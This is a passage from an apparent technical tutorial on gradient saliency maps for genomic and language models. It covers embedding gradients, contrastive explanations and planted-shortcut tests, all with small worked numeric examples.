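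Without such measurements, researchers often report how much a map overlaps with known motifs. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) points out that even an uninformative map overlaps with them to some extent. For example, if a motif covers 12 of 200 letters and a map marks 12 letters at random, on average 6% of the marked letters fall inside the motif, so an overlap of 0.06 is no better than chance. For a 10-letter motif in a window of 1,000 letters, the chance level is 1%. The paper subtracts the chance level and rescales the rest so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect overlap becomes 1. A raw overlap of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.26 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

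Researchers can test saliency methods without known motifs by adding artificial variants with known effects to real genetic data. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, did this with data from about 300,000 people, then tested plain gradients and three other methods on networks that predict height. Some of the added variants were recessive, meaning they affect the trait only in people who carry two copies. Gradients can miss these variants. If x is the number of copies and the effect is ReLU(x − 1), the derivative at x = 0 is zero, although going from 0 to 2 copies raises the output by 1.

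### Words as vectors

Language models use vocabularies of tens of thousands of words and word pieces. They replace each of these with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that they learn in training. The backward pass gives a derivative for each of these numbers, so every word in a text gets a whole gradient vector g. To first order, replacing a word that has the embedding e with one that has the embedding e′ changes the output by

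g · (e′ − e).

This is the same estimate as G_C − G_A for DNA, since the derivative for a word's one-hot entry is g · e.

A saliency map needs one number per word. Two common choices are the length of g and gradient times input, g · e. Suppose the output is a score for positive film reviews, the gradient at the word "good" is (2, 1), and the vocabulary has only three words:

| Word | Embedding | g · e | Predicted change if it replaces "good" |
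|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| great | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| bad | (−1, 1) | −1 | −4 |

The length of the gradient is √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24. It shows that the score is sensitive at this position, but not whether "good" raises or lowers the score. The product has a sign, but it compares "good" with a vector of zeros, which is not a word.

The gradient's length and its product with the embedding also include a part that has no effect on word substitutions. The second coordinate is 1 for every word in the table, so exchanging words never changes it. If g were (0, 5), the length and the product would both be 5, although every predicted change would be zero. This is the same off-plane problem as in DNA, and it has the same remedy. With the original g, subtracting the average embedding, (0.5, 1), from each word before multiplying gives 1, 2 and −3, and the differences between words stay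 the same. Real vocabularies contain more words than the embedding has dimensions, so there are few directions, if any, in which the words don't differ at all. But the gradient still describes the space between words, where there were no training inputs.

As with pixels, the product of gradient and embedding depends on where zero lies. Many models add a position vector to each word's embedding to mark the word's place in the text. Adding (0, −3) to all word embeddings and subtracting it from all position vectors leaves every prediction unchanged. But the embedding of "good" changes from (1, 1) to (1, −2), and its product falls from 3 to 0. The length of the gradient and the predicted changes stay the same.

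When a model splits a word into pieces, gradient-times-input products are easier to combine than gradient lengths. The products add, so pieces that score 2 and −0.5 give the word a score of 1.5. Gradient lengths of 3 and 4 combine to √(9 + 16) = 5 for the whole word. Adding them would give 7, which would make split words look more important than unsplit ones.

### Why this word and not that one?

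A language model gives a score to every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", both "are" and "is" get high scores, partly for the same reason: a verb fits here. A map for "are" mixes the evidence for a verb with the evidence for the plural. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate the two by differentiating the difference between the scores of the predicted word and a chosen alternative. Made-up products show the effect:

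| Word in the text | Product for "are" | Product for "is" | Contrastive product |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| to | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cabinet | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.6 |

The map for "are" alone would show "cabinet" as strong support. The contrast shows that "cabinet" favours the singular and that "keys" determines the choice. If the map uses gradient lengths, one has to subtract the gradients before taking the length. The gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a length of 3, so subtracting their lengths gives 0, but their difference has a length of about 4.2.

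Srinivas and Fleuret's objection doesn't apply to the difference between two logits, just as it doesn't apply to the log-probability. The log-probability compares the predicted word with a weighted average of the whole vocabulary, while the logit difference compares it with one alternative. Changing that alternative can change the map. Yin and Neubig report that these contrastive maps were better than ordinary maps at identifying the words that determine grammatical choices, and helped people guess which of two words a model would predict.

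### Planted shortcuts and large language models

Highlighted words can look convincing whether or not the model used them, so a test of a saliency method needs a case with a known answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings et al., 2021) creates such cases for text classifiers by planting shortcuts, which are simple word patterns that give away the label. If a made-up word appears in training texts of only one class, a classifier can learn to rely on it. Once tests with and without the word confirm that it does, a good saliency method should rank the word near the top. A random ranking of the words in a 100-word review would put it first only 1% of the time.

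They compared four popular types of method in a range of configurations, such as different ways to reduce a word's gradient to one number. Some configurations that earlier research had dismissed found the shortcuts better than those it had recommended. Results also depended on the model and the task, so the researchers advise repeating the test for each new combination. The test covers only simple word patterns, and a method that finds a single giveaway word may still miss evidence spread over a paragraph.

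Work from 2025 and 2026 on large language models gives another reason for caution. The attention self-repair that Edin and colleagues found can hide repeated evidence, such as a city named twice in a prompt. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution* adds second derivatives, which describe how one word's effect depends on another, but these too describe only tiny changes to the original text.

An answer of 500 word pieces consists of 500 predictions, each with its own saliency map. Differentiating the sum of their log-probabilities gives a single map from one backward pass, but if an input word supports one part of the answer and counts against another, its contributions can cancel. The same can happen when summing over the bins of a DNA model.

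The advice to check gradients against direct changes also applies to text. Replacing each of the 20 highest-ranked words in a 1,000-word prompt takes 20 extra runs, and replacing 20 random words provides a comparison. If the two sets of replacements change the answer about equally, the map has not identified the words that matter. The replacements should fit the sentence, because the model may otherwise react to broken grammar rather than the loss of the word.
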